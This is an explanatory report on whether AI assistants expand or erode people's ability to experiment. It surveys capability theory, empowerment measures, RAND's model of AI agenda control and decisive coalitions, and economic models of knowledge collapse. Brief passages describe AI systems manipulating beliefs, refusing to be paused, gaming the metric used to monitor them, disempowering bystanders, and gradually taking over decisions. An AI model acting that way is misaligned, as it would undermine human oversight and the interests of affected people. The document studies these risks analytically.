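# Measuring whether AI assistance expands or erodes people's ability to experiment

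## What the ability to experiment is, and why AI might change it

An experiment, in the everyday sense, is something a person tries without knowing how it will turn out, in order to learn from the result. A commuter might take another route for a week, or a teacher might move the quiz to the start of the lesson. The ability to experiment is the ability to choose something uncertain to try, try it, interpret the result and act on it. AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT that answer requests in ordinary language, can help with each step and can also do many of them for the person. It is still unclear whether this makes people more or less able to experiment. Researchers have studied the question using formal theory, surveys, controlled experiments, business data and records of conversations, but these methods do not all measure the same thing.

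The question also matters outside laboratories and businesses, because people learn by acting. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, connect experiments to agency, the capacity to set goals and act on them to shape what happens. Exercising agency is always a form of experimentation too, because people act on expectations that the outcome may contradict. People who stop trying things, or who cannot interpret the results, lose one of the main ways of finding out that they were wrong.

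### The parts of the ability

Chai and Railton list seven capacities (representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy) and treat each as a separate dimension of agency. Two agents can therefore have different profiles without either having more agency overall. The ability to experiment also has parts that can change independently.

A baker with a small shop who wants a new product for Saturdays has to form an idea, such as a rye bun with plums, and choose it over the other things she could make. She needs the means to try it, such as flour, oven time and a free afternoon. Then she has to interpret the result. If 14 of 40 buns sell on the first Saturday, the cause might be the taste, the price or the rain. After that, she has to persist, perhaps for three more Saturdays, or revise, perhaps by making the bun smaller. She also has to be able to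 survive failure. If her rent depends on this week's takings, she cannot give shelf space to a bun that may not sell, however good her ideas are.

An observer could measure most of these parts fairly easily. The number of distinct products she can name in ten minutes is a rough measure of her ideas, and the money and time one trial takes are a measure of her means. To test how well she reads results, the observer could give her old sales records whose causes are already known to the observer and count how many she explains correctly. Her persistence can be measured by how long she works at a hard problem before giving up. Her spare savings divided by the loss on a typical failure give the number of failures she can afford. Choosing is harder to score because a sensible choice can turn out badly, so the observer would need to look at many choices or at her reasons for them.

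Several of Chai and Railton's capacities correspond to parts of the baker's experiment. Choosing involves decision-making, and reading the result involves learning. The baker's means and savings, such as an oven and a bank balance, have no counterpart because the list covers only what goes on inside an agent. Autonomy, the capacity to exercise the other six more or less without outside control, applies to everything the baker does. It is also the capacity that an assistant most obviously puts in question.

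### Achievements, capability and agency

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen developed a vocabulary for this kind of problem, mostly in work on poverty and well-being. *The Capability Approach* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the standard definitions. A functioning is something a person has achieved, such as being well-nourished or having travelled. A capability is the real freedom to achieve it, whether or not the person uses that freedom. Someone can have formal permission without the capability, as when a woman has the right to vote but the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport. Counting new products would not distinguish a baker who is free to launch one but prefers her old recipes from a baker who has no money to try, because both launch none.

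Sen also observed that people differ in how much they can get out of the same resource. A bicycle gives someone mobility if she has learned to ride, the roads are decent and her society lets her ride. If any of these conditions is missing, the bicycle is worth much less to her. Sen calls these conditions conversion factors, which can be personal, social or environmental. They also affect what people get out of an AI subscription. Two bakers may pay the same fee, but only one may know enough about costs to notice that the price the AI suggests leaves out her rent.

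Alkire's *Concepts and Measures of Agency* (2008) reports Sen's definition of agency as a person's ability to act on behalf of what she values and has reason to value. Acting on those values can conflict with her own welfare. Sen's *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, lectures published in 1985, treats well-being and agency as two views of a person, neither reducible to the other. A baker who keeps testing a loaf that loses money, because she wants an old recipe to survive, exercises agency at the expense of her income. Her income could also rise while she has less say over what the shop makes.

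Alkire takes from Sen a distinction between direct control and effective power that fits AI assistance closely. Direct control means making the choice and carrying out the procedure oneself, whether or not it succeeds. Effective power means that things go "in line with what we would have chosen and because of it", whoever carries out the choice. Suppose an assistant proposes the plum bun that the baker would have picked anyway. She has given up direct control, but she keeps effective power if she described the shop she wants and a different description would have produced a different bun. If the assistant proposes plum buns to every bakery, the match is luck. We can test this by changing her stated wishes and seeing whether the suggestion changes.

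Even a perfect match between what people do and what they would have chosen may leave something out. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen imagines that someone forces Natasha to go out when she would have gone out anyway. She still does what she wanted, but she loses the freedom to choose it. If she were forced to stay at home and polish other people's shoes, she would lose both that freedom and the chance to go out. An independent baker is not in Natasha's position, because nobody has to follow a suggestion, but the manager of a chain bakery who must stock whatever head office's software selects is much closer to it.

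### The baker with an assistant

Now let the assistant suggest the product, price it and interpret the sales. The table sets out what plausibly changes.

| Part of the ability | With the assistant | What sales alone leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Forming an idea | Twenty candidates in a minute, where she had three | How many she could think of without it |
| Choosing what to try | Comparison is quicker; her say shrinks if she always takes the top suggestion | Whether the choice fits what she wants for the shop |
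| Having the means | Costing and planning take less time; flour and oven time cost the same | Whether she could plan a trial on her own |
| Reading the result | An explanation arrives at once; she gets less practice | Whether she could tell a bad price from a wet Saturday |
| Persisting or revising | A second version takes less effort | Whether she would keep going when the assistant is no help |
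| Surviving failure | Better pricing may cut losses; her savings and rent stay as they were | How many more failures she can afford |

With AI assistance, the baker gains ideas and the means to try them almost at once. She gets less practice in choosing what to try or in reading results if she stops doing either herself. Her willingness to struggle with a problem alone could grow or shrink. If sales rise by a fifth, her accounts won't show whether she learned what her customers like, followed good advice without learning anything, or gained customers because the café across the road closed.

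People can hand over a decision without losing agency. *A matter of choice* (2025), the Human Development Report of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), gives weather forecasts as an example. Few people would work out the chance of rain from raw data, and leaving that job to a machine helps them with choices they care about more, from carrying an umbrella to raising crops. UNDP's test is whether ceding a decision expands or contracts people's agency. By that test, a baker who leaves the pricing arithmetic to software and spends the hour on recipes may well gain agency. But UNDP also notes that an AI system's behaviour can change suddenly and without notice after people have come to rely on it, and they may have no way of knowing that it now makes different choices from the ones they were happy to delegate.

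The list of options an AI offers is another worry. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview from the research organisation RAND, the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes what he and the mathematician Alvin Moon call agenda control. The AI shapes which options people see without casting a vote, and people never learn of the ones it left out. A baker who would otherwise have had three ideas gains from seeing twenty suggestions. She gains less, perhaps nothing, if reading them replaces the conversations with customers that used to give her her best ideas. Counting options is therefore harder than it looks, and theorists have proposed several formal measures of how much freedom a set of options gives.

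### Three distinctions that the evidence depends on

Assisted performance is how well a person does with the AI, and unassisted performance is how well the same person does without it. Suppose the baker gets ten old sales records to explain. Before she has ever used an assistant, she explains five correctly, and with one she explains eight. After a year of use, with the assistant switched off, she explains four. The gain from assistance is 8 − 5 = 3, and the change in her own skill is 4 − 5 = −1. A researcher who does only one of these subtractions will find only expansion or only erosion. The second subtraction also needs a comparison with someone who did not use the assistant. If a similar baker improved from five to six over the same year, reliance lowered the first baker's score by two records, not one. How much that loss matters depends on how often the assistant is missing or wrong,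 and on whether she can still tell when it is wrong. Experiments that take the AI away measure losses of this kind, including losses of persistence.

People's sense of their own agency can differ from the agency they have. Boudreaux expects that a loss of agency to AI might feel like convenience, even relief. Sen found that people living in deprivation may lower their expectations in order to cope, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, so contentment is weak evidence of freedom. People can also be too pessimistic about their agency. UNDP asked people in 21 countries how much choice and control they had over their lives, and how much they expected to have in five years as AI spread. In the most developed group of countries, about 45 percent gave a high rating for the present and about 32 percent for the future. In the other groups, the two shares barely differed. These answers reflect what people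 expect, not a change in agency that had already happened, and UNDP says the cause of the gap is unclear.

A group's ability to experiment can differ from that of its members. Alkire quotes Sen's remark that some effective power belongs only to groups, because many liberties "are not separately exercisable". If ten bakers in a town consult the same assistant, each may try more products than before while the town as a whole tries fewer different ones. Groups can also judge results better than most individuals can. UNDP recalls a case from the early twentieth century in which visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox. Most individual guesses were poor, yet their average came within 1 percent of the true weight. Averaging works when people's errors differ and cancel out, but bakers who all rely on the same assistant to judge the market will tend to make the same errors.

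### Two claims about AI

The hopeful claim is that cheap assistance lets more people try more things, and economists have modelled what happens when the cost of a trial falls. UNDP, drawing on Sen, argues that AI can amplify people's freedom and agency when it gives them a wider range of better-informed choices. Its examples include live captioning and image description for people with disabilities, and ColabFold, a free tool for predicting protein shapes that lets people run trials that once needed large computing resources. It also cites findings that AI improves the work of newly hired call-centre staff more than that of veterans, with similar results in writing, software development and consulting. If beginners gain most, assistance should bring in people who could not have made a decent attempt before. However, the call-centre result covers only assisted performance, so it doesn't show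 what the new staff could do alone. UNDP also says the benefits depend on how people design and deploy the systems.

The pessimistic claim is that reliance on AI gradually weakens people and institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed version, which doesn't require AI systems to plot against people or suddenly become more capable. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states mostly produce what people want for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, and so have to serve them reasonably well. In the United States, labour has received about 60 percent of national income for over a century. If AI comes to do that work more cheaply, the systems will depend less and less on people, and people's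 deliberate influence will weaken too. Firms and governments that hold back will lose out to competitors. Losses of influence in one system will spread to others, as when companies spend their profits on shaping regulation. Eventually people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, which Kulveit and colleagues regard as an existential catastrophe.

They connect individual skill to this argument through "anticipatory disinvestment." When people expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it and firms have less reason to teach it. The resulting shortage of skill makes the takeover more likely. For example, a bakery might stop training apprentices to interpret a week's sales because it expects software to do it.

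Much of the argument depends on whether the need for people is really what keeps institutions responsive. Kulveit and colleagues concede that this is hard to see, since nobody has lived without that need. Their best evidence is the rentier state, which gets its revenue from oil or similar sources and so depends less on its citizens, who tend to have less say. Another dispute is whether AI will replace people or mostly work beside them. UNDP points to radiologists, whose jobs seemed at risk a decade ago but who were in as much demand as ever in 2025. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that earlier automation took over narrow tasks, whereas AI may come to compete across nearly all cognitive work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose power. The later steps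 of the argument do depend on this assumption, but anticipatory disinvestment depends on it less, since people may stop learning a skill merely because they expect a machine to have it soon.

Both claims can be true, because they are largely about different quantities. Kulveit and colleagues describe what they call relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer in absolute terms while their share of influence over the economy shrinks. Similarly, the baker can have more products to try than ever while the town's banks, suppliers and landlords take less and less notice of what bakers decide. Boudreaux holds both views. He told RAND that his own agency has grown because he can now build apps and simulations he never thought he could make, but he also thinks that millions of reasonable decisions to delegate could leave no human really deciding anything.

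The claims do conflict about what the same people can do unaided after relying on AI for some time. This is hard to observe because the baker gets new ideas on the first day, whereas a loss of skill may show only when she tries to do without the assistant. Boudreaux gives lost skill as one reason a transfer of decisions to AI could be hard to reverse, because people might get the chance to take control back but no longer have the expertise to use it.

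## Formal measures of freedom and influence

To say whether an assistant has expanded or eroded someone's ability to experiment, we need a quantity that can rise or fall. Economists have tried to measure how much freedom a set of options gives a person. Computer scientists measure how much a person's actions determine what happens next. More recently, policy researchers have started to count the groups of people and AI systems that can settle a collective decision. These measures give exact answers in small cases, where their flaws are also easy to see.

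### Counting and weighing options

Economists call the options open to a person her opportunity set. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) looked for a way to rank such sets by the freedom of choice they offer, and imposed three axioms:

- Any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom, because neither leaves anything to choose.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets never changes which of them offers more freedom.

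Together, these harmless-sounding axioms allow only one way to rank sets of options, which is to count the options. Suppose one baker can make rye bread or plum buns, and another can make white bread or cheese rolls. By the first axiom, rye alone ties with white alone, and plum alone ties with cheese alone. By the third axiom, adding plum to both sides of the first tie makes rye and plum tie with white and plum. Adding white to both sides of the second makes white and plum tie with white and cheese. The two bakers therefore have equal freedom. The same reasoning shows that any two sets of equal size tie, and the second axiom ranks larger sets above smaller ones. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle".

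Sen objected that this ignores what the options are worth to the person. Three dreadful options do not give someone as much freedom as three excellent ones, and a worthless extra option adds nothing. The third axiom also gives implausible results when options are alike. A baker whose only option is an iced plum bun ties with one whose only option is a rye loaf. If both gain a plain plum bun, they must still tie under the axiom, even though the first baker now has two versions of the same bun and the second has a bun and a loaf. Measures of diversity avoid this by starting from a judgment about which options are similar. A simple version counts kinds of product instead of individual products.

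In *Ranking Sets of Objects*, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) survey several ways to take the value of options into account. The crudest is to judge a set by its best option. Twenty suggestions are then worth no more to the baker than the best one, and having a choice is worth nothing in itself. Nehring and Puppe consider a range of preferences a person might have. In their approach, new options add freedom if at least one of these preferences ranks a new option above everything already in the set. Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy derive a ranking that gives each option a numerical weight and compares sets by their total weight.

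Suppose an assistant gives the baker twenty suggestions. Five need equipment she doesn't have, which leaves fifteen. Eight of the fifteen are the same plum bun with different toppings, so the fifteen amount to eight kinds of product. Three of the eight would be worse than something she already sells, whatever she came to want for the shop, which leaves five. Her options have grown by 20, 15, 8 or 5, depending on the measure. The lower figures are more sensible, but someone has to decide which toppings matter and what she might come to want. If the assistant's designers decide, the result reflects their idea of her shop.

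Measures can even disagree about whether freedom has gone up. Van Hees, whose work Barberà and colleagues also cover, separates what is technically feasible for a person from what other people permit. Take the manager of a chain bakery who could make ten products but may sell only the four that head office allows. New software raises the feasible number to twenty and the permitted number to six. Van Hees characterises three rules for such cases:

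| Rule | Before | After | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count permitted options | 4 | 6 | Rises |
| Count forbidden options | 6 | 14 | Falls |
| Share of feasible options permitted | 40% | 30% | Falls |

A more basic difficulty is deciding which options belong in the set. The independent baker could have made most of those twenty buns before she had an assistant, if she had thought of them. The assistant would therefore barely change a measure based on what is feasible, but would sharply raise one based on what she knows about. Another problem, which Basu pointed out, is that people often choose only an action, and the outcome depends on what others do. Each of ten bakers may seem to have the option of being the only shop in town with plum buns, but none of them will be if they all follow the same advice to make them.

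### Empowerment as channel capacity

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure that starts from actions and their effects, which they called empowerment. They treat the world as a communication channel in which a person's actions go in at one end and a later situation comes out at the other. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel, the most information that actions could carry through it. In slightly simplified notation, the definition that Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, take from them is

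E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

where s is the present situation, A is a sequence of n actions and S′ is the situation n steps later. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the result. We can write it as H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s), where H is the uncertainty in bits. The maximum runs over every way of choosing the actions, including at random.

Suppose the baker has four recipes, and each reliably produces its own distinct result. If she picks one at random, an observer needs two yes-or-no questions to identify the result, so the uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Knowing the recipe removes all of this uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If a tool standardises the dough so that the four recipes yield only two different products, her empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit, although she still has four recipes. A tool that lets her reliably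 produce eight distinct results raises her empowerment to 3 bits, but it must also give her at least eight actions, because four actions can never carry more than 2 bits.

Unreliable results lower the capacity. If she has two recipes and each gives the other's result one time in ten, the capacity is about 0.53 bits instead of 1. If every recipe leads to the same result, the capacity is zero.

The formula describes what a person could do. *Empowerment* (2013), a review by Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Polani, stresses that the choice of actions that achieves the maximum differs from how an agent actually behaves. A baker who could try everything but never changes a recipe therefore scores as high as one who does try everything. Empowerment resembles Sen's capability in this respect. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021)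 explains that the original version also counts an effect only if the agent can observe it. This suits experiments well, since people learn nothing from a trial if nobody sees the result.

### Control without understanding

A baker whose oven has four unlabelled buttons, each of which reliably runs a different programme, has an empowerment of 2 bits on the first morning, before she knows which button bakes bread. Rearranging the buttons overnight would leave it at 2 bits. Most people would say she has little power over the oven until she learns the buttons, which she can do by experiment. If she knows what the four programmes are, three trials are enough, because the last button must run the remaining one. Her empowerment is the same before and after those trials, so it cannot measure her ability to learn the buttons by experiment.

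Empowerment scores also rise with control over things that nobody wants to control. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a case in which a person has three steps and might hold any of four goals. One assistant blocks every goal but lets her flip one of seven useless switches, or do nothing, at each step. This gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The other assistant freezes the switches and lets her reach whichever goal she has. She can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or none at all, which gives 13 possible histories, or about 3.70 bits. Choosing the assistant with the higher empowerment score would therefore mean choosing the one that blocks all her goals.

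Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure based on goals, partly inspired by Sen. For each goal a person might have, they estimate the probability that she would attain it if she tried, with a discount for delay. They raise each probability to a power greater than 1 (they suggest 2), add the results and take the logarithm to base 2. They chose this form so that reliable control counts for more than a lottery over the same outcomes. Four goals that she is sure to attain if she tries give a score of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If she would attain each only half the time, the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1 and the score is zero bits, the same as for a single sure goal.

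The baker's score for the oven would rise as she learned the buttons, because the probabilities come from a model of how the person behaves. This makes the measure better than channel capacity for our purpose, but the measurer needs that model and a list of goals. The score will exaggerate her power if the model assumes she understands more than she does.

### Training assistants to raise empowerment

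Ellis and colleagues used the idea of empowerment to train a coding assistant. They reasoned that predictable text, such as routine code, gives a programmer little influence over how a program develops, whereas an unpredictable line often contains a decision. Their method cuts a finished program at a random point and finds the longest continuation that a language model would have given a high probability. The assistant learns to suggest that much and then stop, which leaves the next decision to the programmer. The method doesn't require human ratings or a guess about the programmer's goal.

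A double-blind study of 18 people compared the trained assistant with an untrained version whose suggestions were capped at 20 tokens (word fragments). Each participant worked on a programming problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each assistant. Of the participants, 78 percent said they preferred the trained assistant. They accepted 8.08 percent of its suggestions, against 6.18 percent for the untrained version, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The trained assistant also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person against 333.

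The study is small and used only competition-style problems. It measured preference and acceptance, so it is weak evidence that anyone became more empowered. The training method relies on a rough estimate of an upper bound on empowerment. The study did not test whether participants could program better or worse on their own afterwards. Still, having the assistant stop at decision points is a sensible way to preserve a user's part in an experiment, and a longer study could test it by taking the assistant away.

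Helping one person can reduce someone else's influence. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on small grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to help only the user, then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it was when the assistant acted at random. Across 400 generated layouts in four conditions, an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27 to 56 percent of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. An assistant that inferred the user's goals did so in 49 to 96 percent, with the highest rate when it could freeze the bystander in place. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise.

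Among 106 layouts where the first kind of assistant had disempowered the bystander, an objective that added the two people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. These are simulated people on five-by-five grids, so the percentages don't measure how often this happens in a real town. The mechanism is still familiar. If an assistant books the best market stall for one baker every Saturday, another baker can't try selling there.

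Goal-based measures create risks when an AI system tries to maximise them. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier paper on Heitzig and Potham's approach, lists possible side effects, including manipulating people's beliefs, shifting power from some people to others and sometimes refusing to be paused. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against training a system on the same measure used to monitor it, because the measure then stops being trustworthy. This is a good reason to keep measures of AI's effects on users out of training.

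### Who can settle a decision

When a group experiments collectively, as a bakery chain or a town council does, it matters who gets to choose. Moon and Boudreaux's RAND report, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision. A decisive coalition is a group whose members, if they agree, settle the choice whatever the others want. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition, meaning how many members are people and how many are AI systems.

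Suppose a five-member committee decides by simple majority which new stalls a town market will try. Any three members who agree can decide the outcome, so there are ten minimal decisive coalitions (the number of ways to pick three from five). If all five members are people, all ten coalitions are entirely human. If AI systems hold two of the seats, only one coalition is entirely human, six have two people and one AI system, and three have one person and both AI systems. If AI systems hold three seats, no coalition is entirely human and one is entirely AI.

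Moon and Boudreaux call this route AI enfranchisement. The second route is human disenfranchisement, in which people drop out of the decision. If two of the five human members left and nobody replaced them, the committee would have three minimal coalitions of two people each. Every coalition would still be all human, but fewer people would have a say. The third route is agenda control, which the first section described. If an AI system read twelve proposals for stalls and passed three to an all-human committee of five, the members could compare only 3 of the 66 possible pairs of proposals. The committee would still have ten minimal coalitions, but they would be decisive over far fewer pairs.

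The basic count also treats members as independent. If both AI seats run the same model and always vote together, they need only one human ally to win. Suppose the three people each vote by tossing a coin. The AI pair then wins seven times in eight, losing only when all three people oppose it, while each person is on the winning side five times in eight. A researcher who recorded only that people held three of the five seats would miss this difference in influence.

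In the model's terminal state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Boudreaux told RAND that the AI systems would then be in control, so people could recover their authority only if the systems gave it back, and that removing systems from so many decision processes would be costly and complex. But the mathematical condition alone doesn't show who is in control, because a five-person committee that requires unanimity also has just one minimal decisive coalition, made up of all five members. Measurements should therefore include who belongs to each coalition as well as the number of coalitions.

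The composition of coalitions can also be misleading. If all five members are human but approve whatever an AI system proposes, all ten coalitions are all human, the best possible score, yet the AI system makes every decision. If the two AI members instead vote exactly as two absent stallholders have instructed them, only one of the ten coalitions is all human, but people have given up little more than attending the meeting. The first section's test for effective power would distinguish these cases, because only the second committee's decision would change if the people wanted something else.

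Boudreaux suggested tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks the AI has authority over. The override rate alone doesn't show how well people catch bad recommendations. If they reject two out of 100, they may have caught the only two bad ones, or they may have missed another eighteen. Researchers could find out which is more likely by planting a few recommendations they know are wrong.

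### Parts of the ability and the data they need

| Measure | Parts of the ability to experiment it covers | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Option sets | Ideas; means, if the researcher leaves out what the person cannot carry out | Options the person knows of and could try, with judgments of similarity and value |
| Empowerment | Means to bring about different results and observe them | What follows from each action, including actions the person rarely takes |
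| Goal-based power | Means, plus enough understanding to reach a chosen result | Success rates for many goals, or a tested model of the person's behaviour |
| Decisive coalitions | A group's authority to choose what to try | Voting rules, members, discarded options and the AI's recommendations |

Empowerment and goal-based power can also reflect a person's ability to survive failure, if the researcher measures them over a long enough period. Suppose the baker chooses between a safe product and a bold one on each of three Saturdays. If her shop can survive any result, she has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible histories, or 3 bits. If a bold product always fails and one failure closes the shop, she has only four histories, or 2 bits, because she either closes on the first, second or third Saturday or chooses the safe product every time. A researcher who measured only one Saturday would get 1 bit in both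 cases.

Measuring any of this outside a toy example is hard, because people rarely try every action or pursue every goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a partial way around the problem that uses interaction logs. They define goal revelation as the number of bits an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. Let p be the share of sessions in which people get what they were after, and q the share in which an average session would satisfy a goal by chance. Goal revelation is then at least

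p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

With four equally likely goals and sessions that satisfy one goal each on average, q is ¼. If people succeed in 80 percent of sessions, the lower bound is about 0.96 bits out of a possible 2. If they succeed in 50 percent, it is about 0.21. A company could calculate this every month if it could tell from its logs what each user was trying to do. But the bound describes only people using the assistant, and it could stay high while users gave up on harder goals that the researcher's list left out. It also has to be reported with p, the success rate, because the bound rises again when people get what they want less often than they would by chance.

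Formal measures capture persistence worst. Two bakers with the same oven, savings and recipes have the same options and the same empowerment, even if one gives up after a single bad Saturday and the other keeps going for a month. A goal-based measure could capture the difference, but only if someone had already observed how each baker behaves when a trial fails.

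## Economic models of cheaper trials and weaker learning

Measures of freedom and influence describe a person's situation at one moment. To predict how AI will change that situation, we also need a theory of how people respond when help becomes easy to get. Economists have two such theories, with opposite predictions. In one, cheaper trials make it worthwhile to test ideas that nobody would have tested before. In the other, good advice gives people less reason to learn, and shared knowledge declines.

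### What a trial is worth

The case for expansion comes from research on start-up companies. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, argue that founders and investors can rarely tell in advance which ideas will succeed, so they have to pay to find out. Suppose a venture costs 100 and has a 10 percent chance of paying 800. Its expected value is 80 − 100 = −20, and a founder who goes by averages leaves it alone. Now suppose a trial would reveal the outcome before she commits the 100. One time in ten she learns that the venture will succeed, goes ahead and gains 700. The other nine times she stops. The trial is therefore worth

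0.1 × (800 − 100) = 70

minus whatever it costs. At a cost of 90 she would lose 20 on average, so nobody runs it. At a cost of 20 it is worth 50.

All of the gain comes from being able to stop, which is why economists call it an option value. The venture itself is no better than before, so a founder who went ahead regardless of the trial's result would lose 40 on average, 20 on the venture and 20 on the trial.

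Cheap trials also produce a lot of failures. If founders have a hundred such ideas and each trial costs 90, they try none. If each trial costs 20, they try all hundred, abandon about ninety and earn 5,000 overall. Someone who counted only the abandoned projects would mistake this gain for a decline.

An inconclusive trial can be worth almost as much as a conclusive one. In Kerr and colleagues' example, a project costs $110 and has a 1 percent chance of being worth $10,000, so it loses $10 on average. A test comes out positive 10 percent of the time, and a positive result raises the chance of success to 10 percent. That test is worth up to $89, while a test that showed for certain whether the project would succeed would be worth $98.90.

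Expert judgment is a poor substitute for trials, at least in venture capital. Kerr and colleagues found that about 55 percent of American start-ups that first raised venture money between 1985 and 2009 ended at a loss, while the best 6 percent produced about half of the gross return. At one large, successful investment firm, the partners' initial scores had a correlation of only 0.1 with eventual returns.

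Trial costs had already fallen sharply before the current AI assistants appeared. Industry observers cited in the 2014 article estimated that free software and rented computing had cut the cost of setting up some internet companies from $5 million a decade earlier to under $50,000. Young, first-time founders especially benefited, because investors could afford to test people they would once have turned away. A later section covers business registrations and start-up data, which bear on whether AI is having a similar effect.

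### Obstacles that remain when trials are cheap

If each failed trial also does 60 worth of damage to the founder's reputation, the expected loss is 0.9 × 60 = 54, more than the 50 she stood to gain. Kerr and colleagues note that large companies often keep weak projects going because managers fear for their careers and the money keeps coming, and that organisations which can't stop projects tend to start less adventurous ones. A founder whose trial succeeds may still fail to raise the next round of money if investors have lost interest in her industry. In renewable energy, a convincing trial may require a full-scale plant, and AI assistance doesn't make building one cheap.

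The value of 70 also assumes that the founder reads the result correctly. If she mistakes a third of the failures for successes, she launches 30 ventures that will fail for every hundred trials, and the value of a trial falls to 40. If she mistakes half of them, it falls to 25, which is only 5 more than the trial costs. A loss of judgment could therefore cancel most of the benefit of cutting the cost from 90 to 20. The option-value model takes this judgment as given, while the second theory deals with the learning that produces it.

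### How good advice can run down shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) distinguishes general knowledge from context-specific knowledge. General knowledge applies across many cases, such as how diseases work or how dough behaves. Context-specific knowledge concerns one case, such as this patient's symptoms or this shop's customers. The paper assumes that context-specific knowledge is worth nothing by itself. For example, a doctor may observe every symptom and still be unable to treat a disease she doesn't understand.

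The same effort produces both kinds of knowledge. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug repairs her own system and also learns something other programmers could use. She benefits from the repair, while a public explanation would mostly help strangers. Her contribution is also too small to noticeably change the shared stock of knowledge, so she ignores the public benefit when deciding how hard to work. In the model, AI gives advice about the user's own case. In the basic version, it adds nothing to general knowledge.

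The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of a person's error. Let X be the precision of general knowledge, Y the precision of context-specific knowledge, e a person's effort and t the accuracy of the AI's advice. In plain notation, the core of the model is

Y = p + k·e + t

payoff = b·G(X) + c·G(X)·G(Y) − cost of effort

1/X(next) = 1/(X + m·N·e) + d

Here p is what the person knows about her case at the start, and k is how much each unit of effort adds to it. G is the probability that an estimate of a given precision is close enough to the truth to be useful, and b and c set the value of the decision. In the third equation, each of N people adds m·e to the shared stock of knowledge, and d is the rate at which old knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.

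The payoff multiplies G(X) by G(Y), so general knowledge makes studying one's own case more rewarding. AI advice makes that study less rewarding, because extra precision matters less to someone who already has plenty. With a precision of 1, a person's estimate is close enough 68 percent of the time, and one more unit from study raises this to 84 percent. If an AI first supplies three units, the person starts at 95 percent, and the same study adds only 2 percentage points.

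A small example illustrates the effect on the group. Suppose everyone starts with one unit of precision about her own case, and normal study adds one unit to that and one to the shared stock. Suppose also that d is 0.05 and that a good decision requires both estimates to be close enough. The shared stock then holds steady at 4. When an AI with accuracy 3 arrives, people cut their effort. The table assumes the size of this cut, whereas the full model would derive it.

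| | No AI | AI, effort halved | AI, effort down nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good decisions at first | 80% | 92% | 91% |
| Shared knowledge in the long run | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Good decisions in the long run | 80% | 88% | 72% |

In both cases with AI, everyone gains on the first day and saves effort. Nobody would do better by giving up the AI while others kept it, since her extra study would barely add to the stock of shared knowledge. If effort falls by half, people still make better decisions than before, even though they collectively know less. Their decisions become worse than before only if effort falls much further. A decline in shared knowledge therefore doesn't by itself show that people are worse off.

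### The collapse state and the limit on accuracy

In the full model, the reward for studying one's own case falls as the shared stock shrinks. People then study less, which shrinks the stock further. Whether this spiral stops depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1 percent. If the cost of effort e is e^α/α, the elasticity is 1/(α − 1), and a collapse trap exists only if the elasticity exceeds 4.

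The number 4 comes from what happens when little knowledge is left. Halving a very small stock of knowledge cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, people only halve their effort, which is more than enough, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they cut it to an eighth, so the stock keeps shrinking.

Below an elasticity of 4, knowledge settles at a positive level, though more accurate AI lowers that level. Above 4, a community keeps a high stock of knowledge only if it starts above a tipping point. Otherwise, its stock falls towards zero. More accurate AI raises the tipping point until, beyond a certain accuracy, every community's stock falls to zero regardless of where it started. The AI's advice is just as accurate after this collapse, but nobody has the general knowledge to use it.

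Welfare may rise with accuracy at first, but it falls once accuracy passes an optimal level, which lies below the collapse threshold. In very large communities, the optimum approaches 1/α of that threshold, or about 83 percent if the elasticity is 5. A regulator aiming for the optimum would then be fairly close to the threshold without knowing exactly where it is.

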